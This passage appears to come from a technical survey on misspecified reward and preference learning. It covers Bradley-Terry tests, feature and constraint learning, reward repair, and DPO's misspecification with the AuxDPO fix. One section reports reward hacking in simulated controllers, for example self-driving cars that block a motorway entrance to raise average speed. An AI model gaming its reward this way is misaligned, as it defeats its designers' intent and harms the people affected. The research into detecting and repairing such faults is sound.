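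The system's own choices can also hide the problem. In the earlier example with two actions, once the learner takes the first action only where its reward is always 1, a flat line fits the data perfectly. Krishnamurthy and Athey's algorithm keeps trying every action occasionally, so it still rejects the classes that are too simple. Rejecting them takes at most on the order of d² rounds, where d is now the complexity of the simplest correct class. It takes on the order of d rounds if no way of choosing actions can make a wrong class look right.

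*Universal and data-adaptive algorithms for model selection in linear contextual bandits* (Muthukumar and Krishnamurthy, 2021) studies the simplest version of this comparison. The simple model gives each option a fixed average reward, and the richer one adds a linear function of d features. The test estimates how much the features would reduce the squared error and switches to the richer model if the reduction is large enough.

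Estimating this reduction takes less data than learning the weights. With d features and n observations, fitting all the weights first gives an error of order d/n, while estimating the reduction directly gives an error of order √d/n. For 100 features and 10,000 observations, these errors are 0.01 and 0.001, up to constants. An engineer can therefore learn that a group of features matters before having enough data to learn each feature's weight.

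Both estimates need varied data. One earlier method gets it by choosing options at random in a share of rounds that falls as t^(−1/3), where t is the round number, or about 5% at round 10,000, again up to constants. The method also requires the features to vary enough in every direction. Muthukumar and Krishnamurthy remove this requirement by ignoring directions in which the features barely vary, but the share of random rounds then falls only as t^(−2/9) and is still about 13% at round 10,000. Random choices are harmless in a simulator, but on the road they would give some passengers rides they object to.

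### Tests of the Bradley-Terry model

When people compare options, a learner can also be wrong about how scores turn into choices. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) tests whether any set of scores could have produced the comparisons. The test gives each item its own score and uses no features.

Let π_i be the strength of item i, which is proportional to the exponential of its Bradley-Terry score. If the model is right, item j beats item i with probability p = π_j / (π_i + π_j), so for every pair

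(π_i + π_j) × p − π_j = 0

The test estimates the strengths from the data, then estimates the square of the left-hand side for each pair and sums these estimates. It needs at least two comparisons per pair to correct for noise. If the total is too large, the test rejects the model.

In the earlier example of circular preferences, two thirds of people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so each item has a strength of 1/3 by symmetry. The left-hand side is then 2/3 × 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/9 when most people prefer j to i, and −1/9 when most prefer i to j. The squares for both orders of the three pairs add up to 0.074, whereas preferences that fit the model would give zero.

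Makur and Singh treat "i against j" and "j against i" as separate questions, so their test can also detect a preference for whichever item comes first.

The critical threshold is the smallest average deviation that a test can reliably detect. With n items and k comparisons per pair, it is of order

1 / √(nk)

With 100 items and four comparisons per pair, this is 0.05, up to a constant. No test can improve on this order when people have compared every pair. A test can't assess a pair that people haven't compared, because any preference between those two items is consistent with the data.

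Makur and Singh show that a deviation of order 1/√n is enough for the Bradley-Terry ranking to disagree with a ranking by average win rate. When k is small, this is about the size of the smallest deviation the test can detect, so a ranking can change before the test detects anything.

Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, apply several diagnostics to comparisons made by language models. Two judges, GPT-5 and the open model M-Prometheus-14B, compared the answers of 20 language models to 80 questions in eight categories. Each question came in five wordings, and for each wording a judge compared all 190 pairs of models. The diagnostics were:

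- Deviance, a measure of how much worse the fitted scores explain the data than the observed win rate of each pair does.
- The largest residual, which is the biggest gap between predicted and observed results for any pair, relative to the expected noise.
- A cyclic residual, which measures the part of the preferences that runs in circles and that no scores can explain.
- The error on held-out comparisons, measured against a model that simply repeats each pair's earlier win rate.

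Huang and colleagues call a category likely misspecified if at least two diagnostics exceed their thresholds, and possibly misspecified if only one does. They also tried keeping only the sets of comparisons with the fewest short cycles.

| Judge | Comparisons used | Likely misspecified | Possibly misspecified | No strong warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | all | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | fewest cycles | 0 | 3 | 5 |
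| Prometheus | all | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Prometheus | fewest cycles | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The fall from two to zero for GPT-5 is weak evidence that filtering makes the model right, because removing sets with many cycles naturally reduces warnings about cycles. With Prometheus, filtering slightly increased the number of categories with a warning. Even without filtering, the Bradley-Terry scores predicted held-out comparisons slightly better on average than raw win rates did.

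Cycles seem to indicate unreliable judgements. Sets with more cycles gave rankings further from the public Arena leaderboard. On a scale where 0 means identical rankings and 1 means reversed ones, filtering reduced the average distance from 0.068 to 0.056 for GPT-5 and from 0.083 to 0.070 for Prometheus. But Huang and colleagues note that a judge with a stable bias, such as one towards long answers, can be perfectly consistent and pass every diagnostic.

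A missing feature can go undetected for the same reason. If passengers choose rides by their true discomfort s + 2z according to the Bradley-Terry model, each ride has a consistent score and the test passes, even if the engineer's feature list leaves out cyclists. The test doesn't check whether the listed features can reproduce the scores.

The test can still flag a problem if the engineer treats all rides at the same speed as one item. Suppose that passengers prefer 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.8 on roads without cyclists, but prefer 0.8 to 0.4 in the second town, where the slower ride passes close to a cyclist. These preferences form a cycle, which the test can detect. But the result would look the same if passengers really had circular preferences about speed.

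### Which problems each test detects

The next table assumes that each test has enough data to detect whatever it can detect. The consistency test uses safe and unsafe examples, and the held-out comparison uses ratings, so circular preferences do not apply to either test.

| Problem | Situational confidence | Consistency | Held-out comparison | Bradley-Terry test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula too simple for its inputs | alarm | alarm until there are enough boxes | alarm if the richer class fits better | no alarm |
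| Missing feature that varies separately from the listed ones | alarm | alarm if rides with equal features conflict | alarm only if the richer class has related information | no alarm if each ride is a separate item |
| Missing feature that always varies with a listed one | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm |
| Careless person, complete features | false alarm | false alarm | no alarm | no alarm |
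| Circular preferences | alarm | does not apply | does not apply | alarm |

A Bradley-Terry test mainly tests the choice model, so it shouldn't be relied on to detect missing features. Combining tests is more informative. If β is low but a richer model predicts no better on held-out data, the person may be careless, or the richer model may lack the same feature. If the richer model does predict better, carelessness alone can't explain the low β.

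### How many answers a test needs

Even a simple check can require many answers. Suppose the model predicts that 50% of passengers will approve of a certain ride, and the engineer wants to notice if the true rate differs by 5 percentage points, such as 45%. The engineer shows the same ride to n passengers and compares their approval rate with the prediction.

The standard error of the observed rate is about 0.5/√n. A test at the 5% significance level rejects the prediction when the observed rate differs from it by more than 1.96 standard errors. The test detects a real difference 80% of the time if that difference is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. For a difference of 0.05, this means 2.8 × 0.5/√n = 0.05, so √n = 28 and n = 784.

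The number grows with the inverse square of the difference.

| Difference in approval rate | Judgements needed for one ride |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 49 |
| 0.10 | 196 |
| 0.05 | 784 |
| 0.02 | 4,900 |

These figures are for a single ride chosen in advance. If the engineer tests 1,000 rides at the 5% level, about 50 will raise false alarms even if the model is perfect. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the engineer would need a stricter threshold for each ride, which raises the number of judgements from 784 to about 2,400 per ride, or 2.4 million in total. The engineer would then hardly need a model, because the judgements would directly show how many passengers approve of each ride.

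Tests that pool data across options need far fewer answers per option, but they detect widespread deviations better than isolated ones. Makur and Singh's test can detect smaller average deviations as the number of items n grows, even with a fixed number of comparisons per pair. But if only one pair deviates, its contribution to the average shrinks even faster, so their guarantee covers that deviation only if the number of comparisons per pair grows in proportion to n.

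### What a passed test or an alarm proves

When a model passes every test, the engineer can conclude that its features are complete only under three assumptions, each of which can fail. The tests must have included options where a missing feature would make the model wrong, a wrong model must fit those options badly, and conditions in use must resemble those of the test.

A learner with low regret rarely tries options that its model rates as poor, so the model can be wrong about one of them without the data revealing it, as Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan proved. Random checks help, but a route that makes up one in a thousand options appears only about once in a thousand checks, and the sample-size calculation shows that one answer is far too few to reveal a moderate difference. Engineers can improve their chances of finding an error by checking the options that matter most. For a constraint,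 these are the high-reward options that the model places just inside the limit, because the system is likely to choose them.

As models become more flexible, it becomes less plausible that a wrong one will fit badly. Bobu and colleagues expect that a robot with a rich set of objectives would need to see many varied demonstrations before no objective could explain them all. A longer feature list therefore usually reduces the approximation error but also makes the remaining error harder to notice. Testing on held-out data detects when a flexible model has merely memorized its examples, but not when a listed feature is standing in for a missing one.

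Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a low β doesn't show whether features are missing or the model of human choice is wrong, and a careless person also produces a low β. Repeating questions can help separate these explanations. In the example that mixed comparisons from both towns, a passenger who sees the same two rides again gives the same answer more than 99% of the time, while someone who answers at random does so half the time. If answers are consistent but β is low, the problem is therefore more likely to be the model than carelessness. The repeated rides must match in every respect, including the cyclists, and passengers who remember their first answer may repeat it.

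The assumption about conditions in use is the hardest to check in advance, because no number of ratings from the first town will reveal the missing feature. In the second town, repeated ratings of a single ride can be enough. If the ride's true discomfort is 1.4, the model predicts 0.8, and ratings have a standard deviation of 1, as before, about 22 ratings will detect the difference with 80% probability.

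## Adding the missing features, and what that costs

When a test shows that the feature list is incomplete, the obvious fix is to add features. A new feature can't raise the approximation error ε, because the learner can always give it a weight of zero. But it can weaken the guarantee, which also depends on the number of features d.

### When a longer list helps

Lattimore and colleagues bound prediction errors by ε(1 + √(2d)), which is roughly proportional to ε√d, so new features improve the guarantee only if ε falls by a larger factor than √d rises. Going from 25 to 100 features doubles √d from 5 to 10, so an ε of 0.04 would have to fall below 0.02.

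| Features d | ε | ε√d | Largest prediction error, ε(1 + √(2d)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

In the second row, adding 75 features removes a quarter of the approximation error but makes the guarantee worse. The longer list also requires more queries. With a smallest margin of 0.1, the d/m² formula gives 2,500 queries for 25 features and 10,000 for 100.

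Adding one feature to a list of 25 raises √d by only 2%, so ε has to fall by only about 2% to compensate. Adding a feature that people really care about should easily reduce it by that much. In the running example, adding closeness to cyclists to a list that contained only speed cuts ε from 1 to 0. Adding dozens of speculative features in the hope that one of them matters raises √d much more.

The table compares worst-case guarantees. In practice, a learner with 100 features may well make smaller errors than one with 25, and features that mostly repeat each other add less error than √d suggests. But a new feature is only useful if it varies separately from the others in the data, and closeness doesn't do so in the first town.

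### Teaching a robot one feature at a time

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) lets a person teach the missing feature directly. In its example, a robot arm carries a cup over a laptop and a person pushes the arm away. If no listed feature explains the push, the robot asks for feature traces. To give a trace, the person moves the arm from a position where the missing feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to one where it is weak, such as a comfortable distance away. The feature's value should fall steadily along the way.

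A neural network φ then learns to convert the robot's raw state, such as the positions of its joints and of nearby objects, into a feature value between 0 and 1. Its training loss is

L = −Σ log P(s, s′) − ½ Σ log [P(t, t′) × P(t′, t)]

where P(s, s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))) is the Bradley-Terry probability that the feature is stronger in s than in s′. The first sum runs over all pairs of states on the same trace, with s the earlier one, and it rewards a network whose output falls along each trace. The second sum runs over pairs of starting points from different traces, and over pairs of end points. It is smallest when φ has the same value at every start and the same value at every end, which puts all the traces on a common scale.

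A few traces give the network thousands of comparisons. The traces averaged 39 states, and a trace of that length contains 741 pairs of states. Ten such traces contain 7,410 pairs, and the 90 pairs of starts and ends bring the total to 7,500.

The robot adds φ to its list of features with a weight of zero and returns to the push it couldn't explain. It calculates how much the push changed each feature's total over the planned movement, then adjusts the weight of the feature that changed most.

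Bobu and colleagues compared this with deep inverse reinforcement learning, which fits a neural network reward to full demonstrations of the task. In each of three tasks, both methods started with two features, one of them irrelevant, and had to learn a third. The demonstrations averaged 61 states, longer than the traces, so deep inverse reinforcement learning had more data. But the reward learned through traces was closer to the true one at every amount of data, and it kept improving as traces were added. The rewards learned from demonstrations showed no such trend. Movements produced with the trace-based reward also scored better under the true reward on 100 random pairs of start and goal positions (p = 0.0001).

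The likely reason is that a demonstration mixes information about what matters with information about how much it matters relative to everything else. Demonstrations also mostly visit good states. A trace isolates one feature and is designed to pass through bad states.

Twelve people then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces each. Their features were far better than random ones and not significantly worse than an expert's (p = 0.096), though a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference. Rewards built on their features still beat those learned by inverse reinforcement learning from expert demonstrations on the physical robot. But the experimenters told participants which feature to teach, so the study doesn't show that someone who has just pushed the arm can work out what was missing and teach it.

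Bobu and colleagues expect people to find it cumbersome to teach discontinuous features such as constraints. This may matter less for the passenger in the car, because closeness to cyclists changes gradually and only the limit is abrupt. The passenger could teach closeness with traces, and the learner could then infer the limit from ratings. Bobu and colleagues did not test this combination.

### Asking which properties mattered

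A learner can also get information about features by asking people why they made a choice. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people which of two mushrooms they prefer, which has the better colour, shape and so on, and which properties mattered to the decision. The learner fits a linear reward by minimizing an equally weighted sum of two Bradley-Terry losses, one for whole mushrooms and one for single features.

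The learner also uses the answer about what mattered to generate extra data. It assumes that any feature the person didn't mention was irrelevant, and swaps that feature's values between the two mushrooms. Suppose someone prefers a mushroom with features (0, 1) to one with (10, 2) and mentions only the first feature. The learner then adds a comparison in which (0, 2) beats (10, 1). With six features and only one mentioned, a single answer can turn into up to 32 comparisons.

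In simulations with six mushroom features, this method needed fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning to reach an accurate reward, and its advantage was larger when fewer features mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task with eight features. For that task, real people described their preferences in writing, and GPT-4 converted the descriptions into lists of relevant features.

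In a study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, those who judged every feature separately took longer and were more frustrated than those who only compared mushrooms. Adding the written descriptions removed both differences or made them too small to detect with groups of 12. The experimenters gave participants the reward functions to work from, so describing their own tastes might be harder.

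These questions help with the d in ε√d, since a long feature list is workable if people reveal which few entries matter. But the questions can't reduce ε, because every answer has to refer to a listed feature. If a passenger complains that the car passed too close to a cyclist and closeness isn't on the list, the learner can't use the complaint. An engineer could still learn what to add by reading the complaints that match no feature.

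### Unknown features with a known form

Papadimitriou and Brown, whose method lets people sort behaviours into groups, also offer a version for what they call unknown features. The learner is given a measured quantity z that must stay below a threshold ϑ, but not the value of ϑ or how bad a violation is. It makes small random changes to its current guess and keeps those that make the human rankings more probable. It also sometimes keeps a change that makes them less probable, to avoid getting stuck.

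They tested this on two simulated running robots with an invisible barrier on the track, at position 8 for one robot and 10 for the other. The new method inferred the barrier's position with mean squared errors of 0.073 and 0.20, compared with 69.74 and 103.37 for an earlier method. The earlier method's errors correspond to about 8 and 10 units, so it placed the barrier near the start of the track. But the new method had an advantage, because it received 100 runs labelled good and 100 labelled bad, while the earlier method received 200 runs presented as good, some of which crossed the barrier.

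Knowing the form of a constraint doesn't guarantee an accurate threshold. In their work on learning without unsafe data, Zhang and colleagues tried to recover a barrier's position from a single demonstration when they already knew its form. The true position was −3. They estimated −2.98 for one simulated robot and −2.05 for another, whose demonstrations were further from the optimal behaviour the method assumes.

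In both papers, the engineer had already supplied the position along the track. The same methods could estimate how close to a cyclist is too close, but only if the car measures its distance from the cyclist.

### Constraint learners without a feature list

Other methods use a flexible model to learn the shape of the constraint. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, start from safe demonstrations and a known reward. They train a controller and keep the trajectories that get more reward than the demonstrations, since an expert would probably have done the same if it were allowed. Such a trajectory must break a rule somewhere, but where it does so is unknown. The method therefore marks its states as forbidden if they lie farther than a chosen distance from anything in the demonstrations.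 A neural network then learns to separate these states from the demonstrated ones, and the cycle repeats.

The chosen distance strongly affects the result. If it is zero, nearly everything the expert didn't visit becomes forbidden. In a task where a robot arm had to avoid tall cylinders, one version of the method found 94% of the forbidden region, but only 48% of what it marked as forbidden actually was. The resulting controller violated the constraint in only 0.5% of steps, but it also avoided a lot of permitted space.

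The Gaussian process method of Qiu and colleagues reduces this kind of overcaution by collecting better demonstrations. It samples several constraints that fit the data so far and finds the most uncertain point on the boundary of each. It then picks start and end points on either side of the obstacle, so that an efficient route between them is likely to touch the boundary near that point. Zhang and colleagues instead simulate changes to the demonstrations.

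| Method | Inputs to the constraint | Also required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and Billard | A function of state and action that the user defines | Known reward, distance threshold | Broke a speed limit in 3.5% of steps, against 28.1% for an earlier method |
| Qiu and colleagues | Quantities that a fixed map computes from the state | Known cost and dynamics | Misclassified 0.8% of points for a simulated quadcopter, against 5.8% with random start and end points |
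| Zhang and colleagues | The recorded state and action | Known, differentiable reward | Average overlap with the true forbidden region of 0.71 in four mazes, against 0.43 for the main alternative |

The last result is more impressive because the alternative also had data from behaviour that could break the constraint. On five simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues' method caused 35% to 97% fewer violations than the same alternative.

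The second column of the table matters most when a feature is missing. Peng and Billard gave their network only the robot's velocity for the speed-limit task. Qiu and colleagues defined the quadcopter's constraint on its position, although its full state has 12 numbers. Both choices were right, but they relied on knowing what the constraint was about. If speed is the only input and ride A is among the demonstrations, Peng and Billard's distance rule can't identify ride B as forbidden.

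The method of Zhang and colleagues would receive contradictory evidence. Suppose an expert slows down for a cyclist whom the data don't record. Driving faster would have earned more reward, so the method treats the higher speed as probably forbidden. On another day the expert drives at that speed on an empty road, and the method treats the same input as allowed.

### Correcting a reward that someone already wrote

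Sometimes an engineer has a formula that is mostly right. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep such a formula and learn only what to add to it:

repaired reward = written reward + g(s, a, s′)

The correction g is a neural network that receives the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. The method repeats a short cycle:

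1. Train a controller on the current reward.
2. Collect preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference controller, which can be mediocre.
3. Refit g to all the preferences so far.

The training loss in step 3 has three terms. The first is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second penalizes any correction to behaviours in pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly. The third penalizes corrections to only the preferred behaviour in pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly. A learner could fix a wrong ranking by raising the preferred behaviour's score or lowering the rejected one's, and the third term favours lowering. This suits formulas that score bad behaviour too highly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider such formulas the most common cause of reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way its designer didn't want. Both penalties fade during training,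 so they don't permanently prevent other corrections.

The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks with faulty rewards. In one, the reward for setting pandemic restrictions left out the political consequences of lockdowns, so the controller kept strict rules in place when infections were low. In another, the reward for controlling traffic was average speed, and self-driving cars blocked a motorway entrance to keep other cars out. With the number of preferences available, controllers trained on the repaired rewards performed at least as well as those trained with every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch. Each result is an average of only three runs, with preferences simulated from the true reward. In the insulin-dosing task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the controller worse.

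The correction g can express something the written formula couldn't only if g receives information that the formula leaves out. Suppose an engineer wrote discomfort as s when it is actually s + 2z. If g receives closeness, it can learn the missing 2z. If it receives only speed, the best it can do for rides A and B is add 0.4, giving both 1.0 as before. In the pandemic task, the lockdowns are the controller's own decisions, so g had the information it needed to learn their political cost. The experiment therefore shows that preferences can repair a formula that omits recorded information.

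The second term of the loss can also preserve a formula that is right for the wrong reason. In the first town, speed alone always ranks rides correctly, so the term discourages any correction. Step 2 partly makes up for this, because a controller trained to exploit the formula would soon pass too close to a cyclist, and comparing its driving with a careful driver's would expose the fault. Repairing a constraint this way would still require labels for what is allowed, because comparisons don't show where the limit is.

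### Flexible models and unrecorded inputs

These results partly support the claim that a flexible enough model makes feature lists unnecessary. A neural network can learn the curved constraint behind rides C, D and E, but it can't tell rides A and B apart from speed alone. Most real systems fall between these cases because they record something correlated with the missing feature.

Suppose the car also records the time of day. All rides have a speed of 0.6, and half of them are during rush hour. During rush hour, 90% of rides are like ride B, with a discomfort of 1.2, and 10% are like ride A, with a discomfort of 0.8. At other times, the percentages are reversed. A network with unlimited data predicts the average discomfort for each combination of inputs, which is 1.16 during rush hour and 0.84 otherwise.

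| Inputs | Root mean square error | Largest error | Share of permitted rides that are really forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% |
| Speed and time of day | 0.12 | 0.36 | 10% |
| Speed and closeness | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Adding the time of day makes the model much more useful, but its remaining mistakes are larger. A ride like B outside the rush hour now appears comfortably within the limit. The approximation error ε is still 0.2, because both kinds of ride occur at both times. The improvement also depends on when the cyclists ride. If they start riding at noon, the model will be wrong about most of the rides it permits at that time.

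Adding inputs also gives a network more spurious correlations to pick up. For this reason, Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to train on positions and orientations together, so they used only one or the other for each feature. For their hardest feature, which involved passing between two objects, they got good results only when they reduced the inputs further. Someone who knew the task had to decide what to remove. Whether scale supplies the missing features is a separate question for language models, because they read the whole text of a response.

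### When nobody can find the feature

If the feature stays missing, the learner's model has an approximation error, ε, of unknown size. Earlier algorithms used a known ε to decide how much to explore, and explored more when it was larger. In *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021) prove that a learner doesn't need to know ε. Up to logarithmic factors, their algorithm's regret matches the best possible for a known ε, which is of order d√T + ε√d × T after T rounds. Lattimore and colleagues had left open whether this was possible when the available options change from round to round.

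The learner doesn't appear able to estimate ε first, because ε is a distance from a true function that the learner never observes in full. Foster and colleagues instead run several copies of one algorithm, each tuned to a different guess of ε. For 10,000 rounds, they use nine copies, with guesses of 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 and so on down to 0.0001. A main algorithm picks one copy to act in each round and gradually favours the copies with the smallest losses.

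So few copies are enough because a moderately wrong guess does little harm. If a copy assumes ε′ when the truth is ε, the misspecification part of its regret bound is proportional to

ε′/ε + ε/ε′

This equals 2 for a perfect guess and 3.1 for a guess that is off by a factor of e (about 2.7). Neighbouring guesses differ by that same factor, so some copy is close enough unless ε is negligible.

The algorithm can still lose an amount of order ε√d in every round. In an extension, Foster and colleagues replace d in this term with the average number of dimensions in which the available options differ. A feature such as the weather, which is the same for every ride available at a given moment, then adds nothing to the term. If 90 of 100 features are like this, the square root falls from 10 to about 3.2. This reduction doesn't apply to learning constraints, because rain can make every available ride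 exceed the limit at once.

The guarantee also covers only total regret, so it doesn't ensure that any particular ride is allowed. The main algorithm finds a good copy by letting worse ones act and observing their losses. When the loss is a broken constraint, the algorithm learns from violations that passengers experience. The wider intervals that would protect passengers require an upper bound on ε, which this algorithm doesn't provide.

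The online conformal method is the more suitable fallback for constraints, provided the system has a safe option to switch to. For example, a car that can't detect cyclists could stay off roads that cyclists use.

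## Direct preference optimization as a misspecified model

Engineers who train a language model on human preferences usually don't write a feature list, because the network reads the whole text of each response. The learner can still be misspecified. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, has no separate reward model, so the language model determines which rewards the method can represent.

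### From two stages to one

Two-stage training, the older form of RLHF, works like this:

1. Fit a reward model r to people's comparisons, usually with the Bradley-Terry model.
2. Change the language model to maximize the average of r minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model π₀.

Here β is the penalty strength (written λ earlier), not the inverse temperature of human choices. Step 2 takes a lot of compute because the language model has to keep generating new responses for the reward model to score.

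DPO avoids step 2 by solving it on paper. A policy is the set of probabilities with which a model gives each response y to each prompt x. If the model could produce any policy at all, the best one would again be π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), divided by a factor Z(x) that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. DPO puts the remaining term, called the implicit reward, into the Bradley-Terry formula. It then adjusts the language model's parameters to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Suppose β = 1 and training has doubled the probability of one response while leaving that of another unchanged. Their implicit rewards then differ by log 2, or about 0.69, and DPO predicts that people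 prefer the first response two thirds of the time.

The missing term β log Z(x) varies between prompts, so implicit rewards, like other scores learned from comparisons, can't locate a limit on harm.

As *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes, the formula for the best policy comes from optimizing over all possible policies. A real network can produce only some of them.

### The rewards a network can represent

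Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) analyze the effects of this limitation in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. If there are m possible pairs of prompt and response, a reward function is a list of m numbers, one for each pair. A network with d parameters can produce only a d-dimensional set of implicit rewards, and d is far smaller than m because there are so many possible texts. The true reward therefore usually lies outside the set.

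With unlimited data, DPO converges to a projection of the true reward onto this set, weighting each pair in proportion to how often people compared it. Other learners that fit the Bradley-Terry model also converge to a projection weighted this way, but DPO differs in having to represent both the reward and the policy with a single set of parameters.

Close to the starting model, the set is approximately a linear space. A small change in the parameters θ changes log-probabilities almost linearly, so

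implicit reward of y ≈ β × Σⱼ (θⱼ − θ₀ⱼ) × gⱼ(y)

where θ₀ holds the starting parameters and gⱼ(y) is the rate at which the log-probability of y rises with parameter j. DPO is therefore approximately a linear model with d features, the gradients of the log-probabilities. Nobody chose these features for their relevance to human preferences, since they follow from the network's architecture and its earlier training. The network receives the whole text, so the problem is a formula that is too limited for its inputs, as with the straight line for rides C, D and E.

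### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues show how bad this can get using an example with one prompt and three responses. The good response has a true reward of 2, the best 3 and the poor one 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives these responses, in that order, probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At the start θ = 0, so each response has probability 1/3 and the expected reward is 2.

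The gradients at θ = 0 are 1 for the good response, −1 for the best and 0 for the poor one. The implicit rewards are therefore βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a shared constant. After subtracting 1 from each, the true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and no θ reproduces them.

Suppose people compare only the good response with the poor one. The true difference in reward is 1, so they prefer the good response 73% of the time. DPO matches this by setting βθ = 1, which gives implicit rewards of 1 for the good response, −1 for the best and 0 for the poor one. The learned reward therefore ranks the good response above the best, although nobody compared them. With β = 10, θ is 0.1 and the expected true reward falls from 2.000 to 1.968.

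The next table gives the result for different mixes of unlimited, error-free data, all with β = 10.

| Training | θ | Good | Best | Poor | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.000 |
| DPO, only good against poor | 0.100 | 36.7% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 1.968 |
| DPO, good against poor ten times as common as each other pair | 0.040 | 34.7% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.987 |
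| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.043 | 31.9% | 34.8% | 33.3% | 2.014 |
| Two-stage training with the true rewards | −0.053 | 31.6% | 35.1% | 33.3% | 2.018 |

If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction whenever comparisons between the good and poor responses make up more than about 65% of the data. The starting model gives all three responses often, so a lack of variety in its responses is not the cause.

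Balancing the data doesn't always help either. If training starts at θ = 2, the model gives the good response 87% of the time and the best one less than 2%. When all pairs are equally common, DPO correctly makes the good response less likely, but most of the probability it loses goes to the poor response. The expected reward falls from 1.899 to 1.896.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues base their proposed repair, AuxDPO, on an observation about two-stage training. Near the starting model, the best parameters depend on the reward only through the average of r(y) × gⱼ(y) for each parameter j, taken over the starting model's responses. Two rewards with the same averages therefore lead to the same policy.

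In the example, this average is one third of the difference between the rewards of the good and best responses. The poor response's gradient is zero, so its reward has no effect on the best θ. DPO goes wrong because it still fits θ to comparisons with the poor response.

AuxDPO adds an auxiliary variable δ(y) to the implicit reward of each response and fits these variables together with θ. It requires the average of δ(y) × gⱼ(y) to be zero for every parameter, so the added amounts can't change which policy is best. In the example, this means that δ must be equal for the good and best responses but can take any value for the poor one. The fit then has a unique solution, apart from a shared constant:

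- The good response is worth 1 less than the best, and only θ can explain this. So 2βθ = −1, and θ = −0.05 for β = 10.
- The implicit rewards are then −0.5, 0.5 and 0. Adding δ = 1.5 to the good and best responses gives 1, 2 and 0, which reproduces every true difference.

After training with AuxDPO, the engineer discards δ and keeps θ. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a large enough β, the result comes as close as desired to that of two-stage training with the true reward.

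The proof requires data on enough pairs of responses. If people compare only the good and poor responses, AuxDPO has one equation, βθ + δ(good) − δ(poor) = 1, and any θ can satisfy it with a suitable choice of δ. AuxDPO has then replaced the misspecification with ambiguity about θ, which only new comparisons can resolve.

In a numerical test of the example with 50 comparisons of good and poor and five of each remaining pair, DPO lowered the expected reward to 1.895, while AuxDPO raised it to 2.199. These changes are larger than those in the table because the learned parameters match a β of 1. Two other variants, IPO and DPOP, also did worse than the starting model, each with an expected reward of 1.969. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, and DPOP penalizes any drop in the probability of preferred responses.

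### Tests on language models

Gopalan and colleagues also fine-tuned three language models. They measured accuracy as how often a model scored the preferred response above the rejected one. They tested this on a reward-model benchmark (RewardBench 2) and on exam questions (MMLU-Pro), where the correct answer counted as preferred. The models trained either on part of the same benchmark or on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the starting model.

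| Model and test | DPO, same benchmark | AuxDPO, same benchmark | DPO, UltraFeedback | AuxDPO, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench 2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, RewardBench 2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
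| Qwen3 0.6B, RewardBench 2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons. When the 8B model had to generate its own answers to the exam questions, it got 25.4% right before training. After training on UltraFeedback, it got 27.1% right with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. DPO lowered accuracy in some subjects, such as history, where it fell from 38.1% to 32.6%. AuxDPO used more memory, about 82 GiB on most of the GPUs instead of 29.

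These gains are large, but none of the language-model tests included two-stage training, so the tests don't show whether AuxDPO improves on DPO by moving towards the two-stage solution.

### Whether a strong penalty is realistic

The projection result holds for any β and doesn't need the linear approximation. The three-response example doesn't need it either, because its implicit reward differences are exactly linear in θ. The two-stage formula and AuxDPO's guarantee do need it, so they require a β large enough to keep the model close to its starting point.

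In the example, β = 10 is large enough for the formula to be accurate. It gives θ = −0.05, and the exact optimum is −0.053. With β = 1, the formula gives −0.5, but the exact optimum is close to −1. The expected reward at that optimum is 2.42, well above AuxDPO's 2.20.

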